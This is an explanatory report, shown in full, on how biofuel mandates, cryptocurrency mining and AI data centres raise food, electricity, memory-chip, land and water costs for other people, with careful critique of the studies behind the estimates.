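| Poorest tenth | Effect of food prices | Effect of wages | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, full price rise | −6.0% | +7.0% | +1.0% |
| Rural, partial price rise | −4.0% | +1.7% | −2.2% |
| Urban, full price rise | −6.3% | +0.2% | −6.1% |
| Urban, partial price rise | −3.6% | 0.0% | −3.6% |

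About half of the people in the poorest rural households work in grain farming, compared with 11% in the poorest urban ones, so higher wages can compensate the rural poor but do almost nothing for the urban poor. Rural households that are slightly better off gain less from wages, so poverty rises even when the poorest tenth gain overall. The law pushes about 25 million Indians into poverty, most of them in villages. The number is nearly the same with full or partial price rises, because a smaller price rise also means a smaller wage gain.

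It is hard to tell how much of a world price rise reaches Indian shops. Between January 2005 and May 2011, the price of rice rose by similar amounts in India (72%) and on the world market (68%), but when Chakravorty and colleagues compared monthly changes, they found that only 18% of a rise in the world price reached India within a year. They could not detect any effect for wheat. The government had banned exports and released grain from its reserves, among other measures. Such policies protect a country's own poor, but export bans raise prices elsewhere.

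Chakravorty and colleagues assumed that the full rise in world prices reached India for fruit, vegetables, cooking oil, spices and other foods outside the main groups. The poorest rural households spend 34% of their budget on these foods, and the modelled price rise is about 11%. The resulting loss of 3.7% is over nine-tenths of their loss from food prices in the partial case. Many vegetables are grown and sold locally, so the true loss could be much smaller.

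The mandate in the model is also larger than the one EPA enforced. It requires 21 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel by 2022, made from grasses and other plants that people don't eat. At the model's yield of 1,800 gallons a hectare, this would take nearly 12 million of the 28 million hectares of American land that switch from food to fuel. EPA waived most of this requirement for lack of supply. The 25 million is therefore an estimate for the law as Congress wrote it, and the fuel that refiners used would have had a smaller effect.

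The estimate still circulates without this qualification. In *Get Rid of the Ethanol Mandate!*, Decker (2026) cites the 25 million as a harm caused by the mandate, shortly after explaining that the cellulosic fuel never arrived.

The true figure could be even lower, because Chakravorty and colleagues left out farm profits, reasoning that poor people own few assets. Some poor families farm small plots and sell part of the crop, and the calculation includes what they pay for food but not what they earn from selling it.

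### What surveys found in 2008

Simulations also produced the best-known hunger figures of the 2008 crisis. USDA estimated that 75 to 80 million more people went hungry that year. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose model could not account for a price shock, added this increase to its earlier count. FAO later used further USDA simulations to estimate that more than a billion people went hungry in 2009, up from 873 million in 2005–06. The USDA model left out middle-income countries, including China, Brazil and Mexico. FAO has since lowered its count for 2007–09 to 867 million, according to The Journalist's Resource.

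*The Impact of the Global Food Crisis on Self-Assessed Food Security* (Headey, 2013) compared these simulations with Gallup survey answers from 69 low- and middle-income countries. Gallup had asked people whether, in the past 12 months, they had ever lacked the money to buy the food their family needed. The answers implied that 132 million fewer people had trouble affording food in 2008 than in 2005–06.

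Trouble affording food became more common in many African countries and most Latin American ones, but India improved so much that it dominated the total. In countries with data for both 2007 and 2008, when food prices rose fastest, the total number of people affected barely changed. In a World Bank blog post of the same title, Headey noted that without India the number would have risen by 43 million.

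The survey data also have weaknesses. Gallup usually interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, for a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points. A yes could mean anything from giving up meat to going without meals, and people who are used to eating very little may answer no. Only 14% of Ethiopians reported trouble in 2006, although undernutrition there was very high. Headey's *Was the global food crisis really a crisis?*, an earlier version of the work, relied heavily on China, which accounted for two-thirds of the reported decline, according to Truthout. In China's first survey, detailed income questions came before the food question and may have led more people to say yes. Headey left China out of the 2013 total.

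Even if the surveys are right, expensive food may still have done harm. The simulations estimated what higher prices would do if nothing else changed, but incomes in many poor countries were growing quickly. In the blog post, Headey estimated that in low-income countries a 1% rise in food prices increased the number of people who had trouble affording food by 0.74%, while a 1% rise in income per person reduced it by 2.1%. At those rates, income growth of about 3.5% would cancel the effect of a 10% rise in food prices, but hunger would have fallen further if food had stayed cheap.

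That calculation is less secure than it looks. In the 2013 paper, Headey found that changes in the price of food relative to other goods had no significant additional effect after accounting for inflation-adjusted economic growth. But Headey used national-level survey data, which can easily miss losses among landless workers or in city slums.

### Who is exposed

The evidence of harm is strongest for poor people in cities and others who buy most of their food and whose incomes do not rise with crop prices. They spend a large share of their income on food, and in the Indian study they lose whether the price rise reaches them in full or in part. Landless farm workers are also at risk until wages catch up, especially if their country imports its staples and the government cannot afford subsidies. Farmers who sell more food than they buy should gain. The effect on overall poverty is much less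 certain because it depends on how many people are in each group and how quickly wages respond.

No comparable evidence supports a death toll. Goklany estimated deaths by applying an average death rate to the people who, according to a model, had fallen below the poverty line, and did not observe any increase in deaths. A better estimate would compare death records from places where world food prices reached local markets with records from places where they didn't, over the same months. Even then, researchers would have to work out how much of the price rise biofuels caused.

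## What cryptocurrency mines and AI data centres do to electricity bills

Ethanol production raises the price of corn almost everywhere at once, so researchers have no unaffected region for comparison. Electricity is easier to study because power lines have limited capacity, so prices can jump in one area while hardly moving in another. The Bitcoin network, which uses electricity, is also much closer to a pure maximiser than an ethanol refiner is.

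### Why miners keep buying power

Bitcoin's guessing contest pays out about 450 coins a day, however much electricity the miners use. A miner who makes 1% of the guesses can expect about 1% of the coins, so a miner who adds machines only gets a bigger share of the same total.

Suppose a coin sells for $100,000, which gives miners $45 million a day to share, and the network uses 600,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a day. Miners then earn $75 per MWh. A miner who pays $50 per MWh makes money and has a reason to buy more machines, while one who pays $90 switches off. As miners add machines, the same $45 million is spread over more electricity. At 900,000 MWh a day, they earn only $50 per MWh, which just covers the first miner's electricity, so the expansion stops. In practice it stops sooner, because miners also pay for the machines.

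If the coin's price then doubles, miners earn $100 per MWh and start expanding again. The price they are willing to pay for power therefore depends on the coin's price, even if their neighbours need the same power to heat their homes.

### What mining cost people in upstate New York

Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, used swings in the Bitcoin price as a natural experiment to measure the harm that mining does to other electricity customers. When the price rises, miners in upstate New York use more power, and suppliers have to turn to more expensive sources to serve everyone else. Traders around the world set the price without considering the weather or the economy in upstate New York, so the swings change the demand for electricity where there are mines for reasons unrelated to local households.

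The researchers combined monthly records of each town's electricity use with wholesale prices. They searched local news for mines and found them in 13 of the state's 62 counties, according to Morse's slides. They estimated how much households and small businesses cut their electricity use when prices rise, and calculated what their bills would have been without the mines.

Households paid an extra $204 million a year and small businesses an extra $92 million. That is $88 for the average household and $168 for the average small business, according to a summary by SSTI, a group that follows technology policy. Local governments collected more business taxes, but Benetton and colleagues found that the extra revenue offset only a small part of the higher bills.

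An extra $7 a month is a small harm compared with the food price rises described earlier, though it matters more to a family that already struggles to heat its home. As with corn, part of the money is a transfer, in this case to power producers, and the people who receive it may live far from those who pay.

This is better evidence of cause than anything in the ethanol dispute, but it has weaknesses. A search of local news can miss unreported mines. Miners also choose places where power is cheap, which would bias a simple comparison of towns with and without mines. Using the Bitcoin price helps with that problem because the price changes from month to month while the mines stay where they are. The results would still be misleading if Bitcoin booms tended to coincide with something else that raised local demand for power.

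Benetton and colleagues also looked at China, where most of the world's mining took place until the government banned it. Electricity prices there were fixed, so mines could not push them up. But there was still only so much power to share, so in cities where miners arrived, electricity was rationed for other customers, and wages and investment fell.

### How data centres affect other people's bills

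Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). Some of that went to storing files and streaming video rather than to AI. The growth matters more than the level. American electricity demand rose by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then by 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, partly because of data centres. Most older data centres draw a couple of megawatts or less. Companies now usually ask to connect sites that draw more than 100 megawatts, and some approach 1,000.

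A new data centre can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for every unit it uses. Each hour, the grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant running generally sets the price paid to all of them, so a large new customer can raise the price for everyone.

Many American grid operators also run a capacity market, an auction in which they pay power plants to be available in future years. Customers cover the cost, even for plants that hardly run. Finally, a data centre may need new power lines and substations, and utilities usually recover their cost from customers over decades.

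PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, gives the following wholesale costs for January to July:

| Dollars per MWh | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 51.51 | 75.47 | +23.96 |
| Capacity | 8.11 | 19.34 | +11.23 |
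| Transmission | 18.24 | 19.38 | +1.14 |
| Other | 1.71 | 2.34 | +0.63 |
| Total | 79.57 | 116.53 | +36.96 |

The total rose by 46%, although customers used only 1.8% more electricity. About two-thirds of the increase was in energy prices, which rose for several reasons other than data centres. In the first half of the year, more expensive fuel accounted for 35% of the increase in the hourly energy price. Another 45% came from penalty prices, which apply when a power line is over its limit and no available plant can relieve it. These prices can reach $2,000 per MWh by default.

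Overloads on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines became almost five times as common, mainly during a winter storm in January. The monitor also thinks PJM triggers the penalties too readily by lowering its lines' official limits. Data centres may still have contributed by crowding the grid. Lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" exceeded their limits for several hours one day in May. But the monitor's estimate of what data centres cost other customers covers only capacity.

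### Rerunning the auctions without data centres

PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a safety margin, and buys commitments from power plants. Plants whose bids it accepts generally receive the same price, which PJM quotes in dollars per megawatt per day. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price was $28.92 for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. It has been above $320 in all three auctions since then, and would have gone higher without a temporary cap.

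To estimate the effect of data centres, Monitoring Analytics removes them from the demand forecast and reruns the auction with the same bids. Monitoring Analytics (2026) gives the estimates for the 2026–27 and 2027–28 auctions, and S&P Global (2026) gives the one for 2025–26. BTW Media gives the estimate for 2028–29 and the total for all four auctions. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

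| Year starting in June | Total cost (billions) | Added by data centres (billions) | Share of total | Increase over the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.7 | $9.3 | 64% | 174% |
| 2026 | $16.1 | $7.3 | 45% | 82% |
| 2027 | $16.4 | $6.5 | 40% | 66% |
| 2028 | $16.4 | $6.3 | 38% | 62% |
| All four | $63.6 | $29.4 | 46% | 86% |

The monitor has the power plants' real bids and knows the auction rules, so its counterfactual is far more precise than those in the ethanol studies. But the monitor assumes that owners would have made the same bids if they had never expected data centres to arrive. Without that prospect, some would probably have closed old plants or cancelled upgrades, and the price would have been higher than in the monitor's rerun. The estimate is therefore more reliable for a single auction than for a decade.

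The cap limits the price in the real auction, and therefore the gap between that price and the rerun price. Utility Dive reports that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions. Without it, the shares for those years would have been larger, so the falling share doesn't mean that data centres are becoming less important.

The auction total also overstates what customers pay. As PJM (2026) points out, some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so the auction price doesn't affect all of their power. According to Industrial Info Resources, how quickly the rest of the cost reaches a household depends on its utility and state regulators.

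For January to July 2026, the monitor estimated that data centres added $10.48 per MWh to wholesale costs, an increase of 9.9%. A household that uses 10 MWh a year, close to the American average, would pay about $105 more a year if its utility passed on the full amount. This is similar to the $88 that mining cost households in upstate New York, but it affects a region of 67 million people. The costs from the two latest auctions will begin in June 2027 and June 2028.

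AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). The first of the expensive capacity years began that month.

### How much of the rise belongs to each buyer?

The reruns remove all data centres together, so they don't measure how much one company or building is responsible for, and that question may have no single answer.

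Suppose a market supplies 100 units of power at a price of $10. Supplying 101 units would raise the price to $12, 102 units to $16, and 103 units to $24. Three data centres arrive and each buys one unit, so the price rises by $14, from $10 to $24. If any one of them left, the price would fall by $8, to $16. By that test, each data centre is responsible for $8 of the increase, but the three shares add up to $24, which is $10 more than the whole increase.

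The separate effects add up to more than $14 because each extra unit of power costs more than the one before, and the test treats every data centre as the last to arrive. If we add the data centres one at a time instead, they raise the price by $2, $4 and $8, which sums to $14. But then the blame depends on the order of arrival, even though all three use the same amount of power. Averaging over every possible order gives each of them $4.67. That seems fair for identical buyers, but it is a way of dividing the bill, and the price wouldn't fall by $4.67 if one of them left.

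Without this one data centre, the price would have risen by $6 instead of $14. Its opponents can therefore blame it for more than half of the increase, while its owner can reply that the price would have risen anyway. The $8 difference is the useful number for deciding whether to allow one more data centre, but the full $14 is what the whole industry has cost other customers.

A price cap can produce the opposite result. If regulators cap the price at $12 in the same market, suppliers offer only 101 units, two fewer than the 103 demanded. If one data centre leaves, demand falls to 102, which still exceeds supply, so the price stays at $12. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that their data centre has no effect on the price, even though together the data centres have raised it from $10 to $12 and caused a shortage. PJM's latest auction was similar in that the price was at the cap and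 capacity was 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability standard.

The order of removal also affects how to read the monitor's result for the 2027–28 auction. Of the $6.5 billion that it attributed to data centres, about $6.2 billion came from data centres that companies hadn't built yet. The remaining $0.3 billion is the saving from removing the existing data centres after the planned ones, when the market is no longer short of power. Removing the existing ones first could give a very different figure.

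Other explanations for PJM's high prices have the same problem. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM's auction design and modelling errors in *Full of Cold Air*, and estimate that these cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells energy data and a reconstruction of PJM's model, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Greene and Willey (2026) argue in an opinion article, *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, that PJM's market came to depend too much on short-term prices.

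These accounts are consistent with the monitor's reruns. Extra demand raises prices most when supply can't grow, so bad market design may have greatly increased the amount data centres added to everyone else's bills. Because the two costs overlap, the $12 billion and the $29.4 billion can't meaningfully be added together or subtracted from one another.

Supply has been slow to respond. Power Magazine reports that the latest auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, while PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts. New Jersey's investigators say investors are holding back because they don't know how many data centres companies will build, and because PJM keeps considering major changes to the market's rules.

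### Why prices often fell in states with growing demand

In apparent contrast, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that average retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in American states where demand grew more.

The explanation is that much of an electricity bill pays for things that cost the same however much power people use, such as existing power lines. In simplified form:

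**average price = fixed costs ÷ electricity sold + wholesale cost per unit**

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 million MWh and pays $40 per MWh for wholesale power. A data centre then increases the utility's sales by 10%.

| Dollars per MWh | Fixed costs | Wholesale cost | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| After, if nothing else changes | 91 | 40 | 131 |
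| After, if the wholesale cost rises by $15 | 91 | 55 | 146 |
| After, if fixed costs rise by 15% | 105 | 40 | 145 |

A data centre can lower other customers' bills in a state where power plants and lines have spare capacity, because it pays part of the grid's fixed costs. That advantage disappears once the wholesale cost rises by more than about $9 or the utility has to build a lot of new equipment, so new demand can raise bills where plants and lines are already full.

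The findings also cover different periods. PJM's capacity price did not jump until June 2025, after the years in the Berkeley and Brattle comparison.

That jump would be hard to detect by comparing states anyway, because PJM's auctions usually set one price for most of its territory. Data centres in Virginia make capacity more expensive in Ohio and New Jersey as well. Virginia's customers share their fixed costs with the data centres, but customers in all 13 states pay the higher capacity price. Data centres can therefore seem to lower bills in Virginia when the state is compared with its neighbours.

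The finding has two other limitations. Companies like to build where power is cheap, so low prices may attract demand as well as result from it. The average price can also fall without anybody paying less. If households pay 17 cents a unit and a new data centre that uses as much power as they do pays 8 cents, the average drops from 17 cents to 12.5, but the households' bills stay the same.

A study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres were paying the full cost of serving them under existing rates. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that the same study projected that future demand would require much more generation and transmission. This could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility. So the industry's growth can make power more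 expensive for other people even if each data centre covers its own costs today.

Where the grid has no spare capacity, other users may have to wait for a connection. In parts of West London, data centres helped to use up the local network's capacity, and from 2022 some housing developers heard that they might not get an electricity connection until 2037. The network operator allocated capacity on a first-come, first-served basis. Marciniak points out that population growth and other development also added to demand. Studies of electricity prices would not capture the harm from this delay or from the rationing in Chinese mining cities.

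### Measuring prices near data centres

In September 2025, Bloomberg News reported that wholesale electricity in areas near data centres cost as much as 267% more than it had five years earlier. Its reporters had compared prices at many points on the grid. News reports and politicians often repeat the figure as a claim that data centres have raised electricity prices by 267%.

That figure is the largest increase, not the average, and it refers to wholesale power, which is only part of a household's bill. The comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. Most importantly, the calculation doesn't estimate what prices would have been without data centres. Gas prices and crowded power lines would have raised them in many of those places anyway.

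Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, tried to isolate the cause by using the release of new AI models as a natural experiment. They compared changes near the developers' data centres with changes in similar areas elsewhere. If prices rose by 30% near the data centres and 10% in the comparison areas, this method would attribute the remaining 20 percentage points to AI. They found that wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected part of PJM, and estimated that power quality near data centres got worse by the equivalent of half to one extra outage a year.

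The design is sensible, but release dates are a poor guide to when AI uses electricity. Developers train a model for weeks or months before they release it, and people start using it gradually afterwards. A company can run the new model on chips that ran the old one, so total power use may hardly change on release day. Golden and colleagues used release dates because companies rarely disclose where and when they train their models, and the researchers could verify training information for only four models.

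The researchers ran several checks, including tests with random dates and places, to see whether the method would find effects where there shouldn't be any. These tests make chance a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out that developers release models when demand for computing, and perhaps for power, is already rising where they operate.

The size of the effect on fossil fuel use is also unclear. Golden and colleagues describe the extra generation as hundreds of gigawatt-hours in one place and as terawatt-hours, a unit a thousand times larger, in another. They compare it to the yearly use of about 45,000 households, which would be a little under 500 gigawatt-hours, so the smaller figure is probably right.

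For now, the 25% is best read as a sign that the effect on prices could be large in some places. The Bitcoin study is more convincing because a higher coin price gives miners an immediate reason to use more electricity, while a release date has no such reliable connection to power use. If AI companies published each site's hourly electricity use, researchers could estimate how data centres affect electricity prices, as Benetton and colleagues did for mines.

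Golden and colleagues argue more persuasively that a company can match all of its yearly electricity use with renewable energy certificates and still push up the price of power in the hours when it is scarcest. Many technology companies buy certificates for as much renewable electricity as they use over a year, but their data centres also need power on windless evenings, when the extra supply may come from a gas plant. Generating and storing power at the data centre itself would do more to prevent these price increases.

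### Paying for data centres that may never open

PJM plans to hold an auction in December 2026 to buy capacity for the year starting in June 2029. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, consumer advocates from several states and the market monitor asked PJM to wait until it had taken data centres out of the demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten the grid's reliability.

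Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, had raised similar concerns in an August letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). PJM was introducing stricter checks on which large projects belong in its forecast, but it usually finishes a new forecast in February, two months after the auction. Local authorities had also become less willing to approve data centres, so some projects in the old forecast might never go ahead.

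Customers pay for capacity that nobody needs if PJM's forecast is too high, but PJM may not have enough power for everyone if it leaves out data centres that do open. The reruns don't test the forecast, so they can't show which mistake is more likely.

Utilities face the same problem when they build power lines for a customer who then uses less power than expected, or never arrives. Faivre and Cen note that, if regulators agree, utilities can recover the shortfall from their other customers. Households can then pay more because of a data centre that has never used any electricity. Ohio now limits this risk by requiring large data centres to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

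## What AI demand does to memory-chip, land and water markets

Data centres also compete with other buyers for memory chips, land and water. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October 2026. Most of this is for data centres, equipment, energy and long leases, though some is for unrelated items. These companies can outbid almost anyone, but how much this hurts other people depends on what the companies are buying.

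### Memory chips

Every phone and computer needs DRAM, the memory that holds data while the device is working. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Manufacturers make both HBM and ordinary DRAM from silicon discs called wafers, and S&P Global (2026) reports that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

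Suppose the manufacturers make ordinary memory from 100 wafers and then switch 20 of them to HBM. The supply of ordinary memory falls by 20%, but the 20 wafers of HBM hold less data than seven wafers of ordinary memory would have. According to GMT8 Press' *Q4 DRAM prices continue to rise* (2025), the market researcher TrendForce described a shift of this kind in September 2025, when the three companies were giving priority to HBM and server memory over memory for phones and PCs. Data centres also need ordinary memory for their servers, so they buy part of what is left.

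Phone and computer makers buy much of their memory at contract prices negotiated with manufacturers. In September 2025, TrendForce expected these prices to rise by 8 to 13% in the last quarter of the year. In October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18 to 23%, and by late November it was 45 to 50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) describes the largest increase, which came early in 2026. The later forecasts in the table come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). NAND flash is the memory that stores files when the power is off.

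| Forecast rise over the previous quarter | Ordinary DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | – |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% | 55–60% |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% | 10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Together, the four DRAM increases would make the price 3.4 to 4 times as high as in the summer of 2025. This excludes the second quarter of 2026, when at least some prices kept rising. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the chip's price had set a record nineteen months in a row.

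Sales figures suggest that demand drove most of the price increase. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. A cut in supply alone would have reduced shipments. If only demand had changed, these figures would imply a supply elasticity of about 0.03, lower than the 0.11 that Berry, Roberts and Schlenker estimated for staple crops. But the average price includes HBM, so part of its rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive products.

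### Who pays for the memory shortage

Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current type of computer memory, cost 363% more in September 2026 than a year earlier. They also quote a forecast from the research firm IDC that the average smartphone will sell for $581 in 2026, up 27.6%, and that shipments will fall by 16.7%. If that forecast is right, people will spend about 6% more on phones in total and buy a sixth fewer. The average price also rises if manufacturers stop making their cheapest models, so the same phone may not cost 27.6% more, but losing those models hurts the people who can least afford another one.

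Memory manufacturers are profiting from the shortage. In the quarter that ended around August 2026, Micron's phone and PC unit was its only unit to ship less memory, yet that unit's operating margin rose to 88%, from 29% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The cloud memory unit's margin was 76%. That gap would give a company free to choose a reason to move some production back to phones and PCs, unless phone and PC makers were already buying all the memory they could afford.

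Long-term contracts make such a move harder. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year deals. These contracts protect the largest buyers from a shortage and make it worse for everyone else. If contracts cover 70% of supply and manufacturers produce 3% less than planned, the whole shortfall falls on the buyers who share the other 30%, and they get 10% less.

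AI demand is only one reason memory got expensive. Fortune (2026) describes a repeated cycle in which high prices lead manufacturers to build too much capacity, then prices collapse and they cut back. They cut production in the slump of 2022 and 2023, which left less memory available when AI demand surged. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reports that in October 2025 sellers were also holding back stock because they expected higher prices, and that DDR4, an older type of memory, was especially scarce.

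Buyers also stockpiled memory. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) put the average stock of phone-memory buyers at 12 to 14 weeks. Stockpiling raises prices while stocks are growing and lowers them when buyers use the stocks up. Some of this stockpiling was probably a response to AI demand, much as merchants stored corn in 2006 before new distilleries opened. Counting all of it as a separate cause would therefore understate AI's effect. AI's exact share of the price increase can't be calculated from the price series alone, because they don't show what prices would have been without AI demand.

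All three manufacturers are adding supply by bringing new factories into use, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reports that Micron planned to invest more than $25 billion in its 2026 financial year and to increase that by over $10 billion the next year. Even so, Micron expects supply to be tighter still in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron benefits when customers fear a shortage, but its spending suggests it does expect demand to last.

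Buyers without long-term contracts may struggle most. Industry sources expected leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). That is hard to reconcile with manufacturers expanding their factories, unless the sources meant supply to customers without long-term contracts.

### How much land data centres use

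Data centres need far less land than biofuels do. Epoch AI measured some of the largest sites, including OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas (3.5 square kilometres), and Meta's Hyperion (11 square kilometres). The blogger Andy Masley estimates that all American data centres will occupy about 1,400 square miles by 2028, including the land around the buildings. This estimate is rough but probably not too low, because the country has about 580 data centres of the largest type, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026), and even at 1.25 square miles each they would cover only about half that area.

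Masley's figure equals 0.36 million hectares, which is 1% of the 36 million hectares that proposed biofuel mandates worldwide would need and about 3% of the area that grows corn for American ethanol. Even if every data centre replaced a cornfield, the effect on world food prices would be very small.

Powering a data centre can take more land than the data centre itself. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list two solar farms linked to data centres, which use 7 to 8 acres for each megawatt they can produce in full sun. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum on average, so a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts around the clock would need roughly 30,000 acres of solar farms, about eleven times the area of Hyperion. Gas or nuclear power would need much less land.

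### What happens to land and house prices

Data centres need little land overall, but their developers often want the same sites as home builders, close to power lines and cities. Most of the evidence from Northern Virginia comes from reports of single sales. In Prince William County, a data-centre developer paid $31 million for land with permission for 250 homes, according to GlobeSt's *Data centers muscle in on developers' turf* (2026). Williams (2026), in *4 Major Data Center Deals Changing NoVA's Landscape*, reports that 97 acres near Leesburg sold for $615 million, a record of over $6 million an acre.

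The home builder Stanley Martin has gained from this competition. It assembled a 270-acre site in the county for $51.3 million, or $190,000 an acre, and later sold 188 acres of it to Amazon, according to CoStar's *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges*. Amazon paid about $3.7 million an acre, nearly twenty times as much. Some of that increase probably reflects permission to build data centres there. People who would have lived in homes there lose out when data centres outbid housing, even though the builder does not.

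Data centres accounted for 30% of American spending on development land in the first quarter of 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, but the $3.3 billion bought only 16 parcels, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices*.

Farmers who own their land can refuse to sell it. *Farmers increasingly rejecting data center bids for land* (Hanrahan, 2026) describes a Wisconsin farmer who turned down $80 million and other landowners who declined offers of more than $120,000 an acre. Tenant farmers cannot refuse if their landlord accepts. High land prices do little to discourage buyers. Axios puts the cost of a typical 62-megawatt project at $2.1 to $2.4 billion, so even 500 acres at $120,000 each would add less than 3%.

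The best study of farmland prices examines purchases by a state government rather than a data-centre company. From late 2021, Indiana bought farmland in Boone County for an industrial district, at well above the usual price. *State-Led Land Acquisition and Farmland Prices* (Kunwar, Fiechter and colleagues, 2026) compares sales there with sales in the rest of the state before and after the project. It estimates that the project raised prices in Boone County by roughly 40%, though some of its estimates imply more than 50%. In neighbouring counties, prices rose by about 7% and the effect faded over time. The study covers only one affected area, but it shows that a single rich buyer can make land more expensive for farmers who never deal with it.

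Across the Midwest as a whole, however, farmland values have recently fallen after inflation. Farm Policy News' *Inflation-Adjusted Midwest Farmland Values Fall Most Since 2016* reports that lenders in a survey said data centres and solar farms were supporting prices. The pressure may grow, because 67% of planned data centres are in rural areas, compared with 13% of existing ones, according to Pew figures in *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026).

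Studies of house prices disagree, partly because they make different comparisons. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) compares American counties between 1995 and 2020. Because companies choose where to build, the study predicts each county's data-centre growth from its distance to major fibre-optic cables, its share of the country's urban graduates in 1980, and the industry's growth abroad. When a county's total data-centre revenue grew by an extra factor of about 2.7, its house prices rose by an extra 18 percentage points. The average rise over the 25 years was 109%.

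The 1980 graduate share is a weak point, because house prices soared in many highly educated cities for reasons unrelated to data centres. In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues instead used places where terrain made cable routes cheap and where companies could connect to the cables. House prices still rose, but so did employment and incomes. Richer residents may therefore have pushed up prices, rather than competition for land, though renters pay more in either case.

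*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a student thesis on Virginia and Texas, compared homes within 1.5 miles of a data centre with homes 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect on prices was close to zero. This comparison would miss an increase that affected both groups equally, so it doesn't contradict the county study. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) found higher prices closer to data centres, but this may be because companies build in expensive suburbs.

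### Water shortages and water bills

Data centres use water mainly for cooling, often by evaporation. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres would take 0.6 to 1.1% of the water in American public systems in 2030 if they become no more efficient. Most of that water would evaporate instead of returning to a river or treatment plant, so their share of the water that these systems' customers use up would be higher, at 4 to 7%.

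The main problem is demand on the hottest days, which these yearly totals don't show. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with average use of 23,000 gallons a day and a requested maximum of 700,000. That peak is 30 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for a typical customer. In West Des Moines, Iowa, measured use by large data centres in the busiest month was 4.3 times the average.

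Pipes and treatment plants have to be big enough for the busiest day, so the Wisconsin data centre needs 12 to 20 times as much capacity per gallon of annual use as a typical customer. If the utility charges everyone the same price per gallon, other customers pay for most of the capacity the data centre needs. A connection fee or a charge for reserved capacity can prevent this.

Higher water charges and water shortages are separate harms. A town with plenty of water may still raise its rates to pay for bigger pipes, and low rates do not guarantee that there is enough water for new homes. Han and colleagues describe a shortage in Newton County, Georgia, where a new data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day. That could use up the county's entire surplus, and a representative of its water authority told a reporter, "we just don't have the water".

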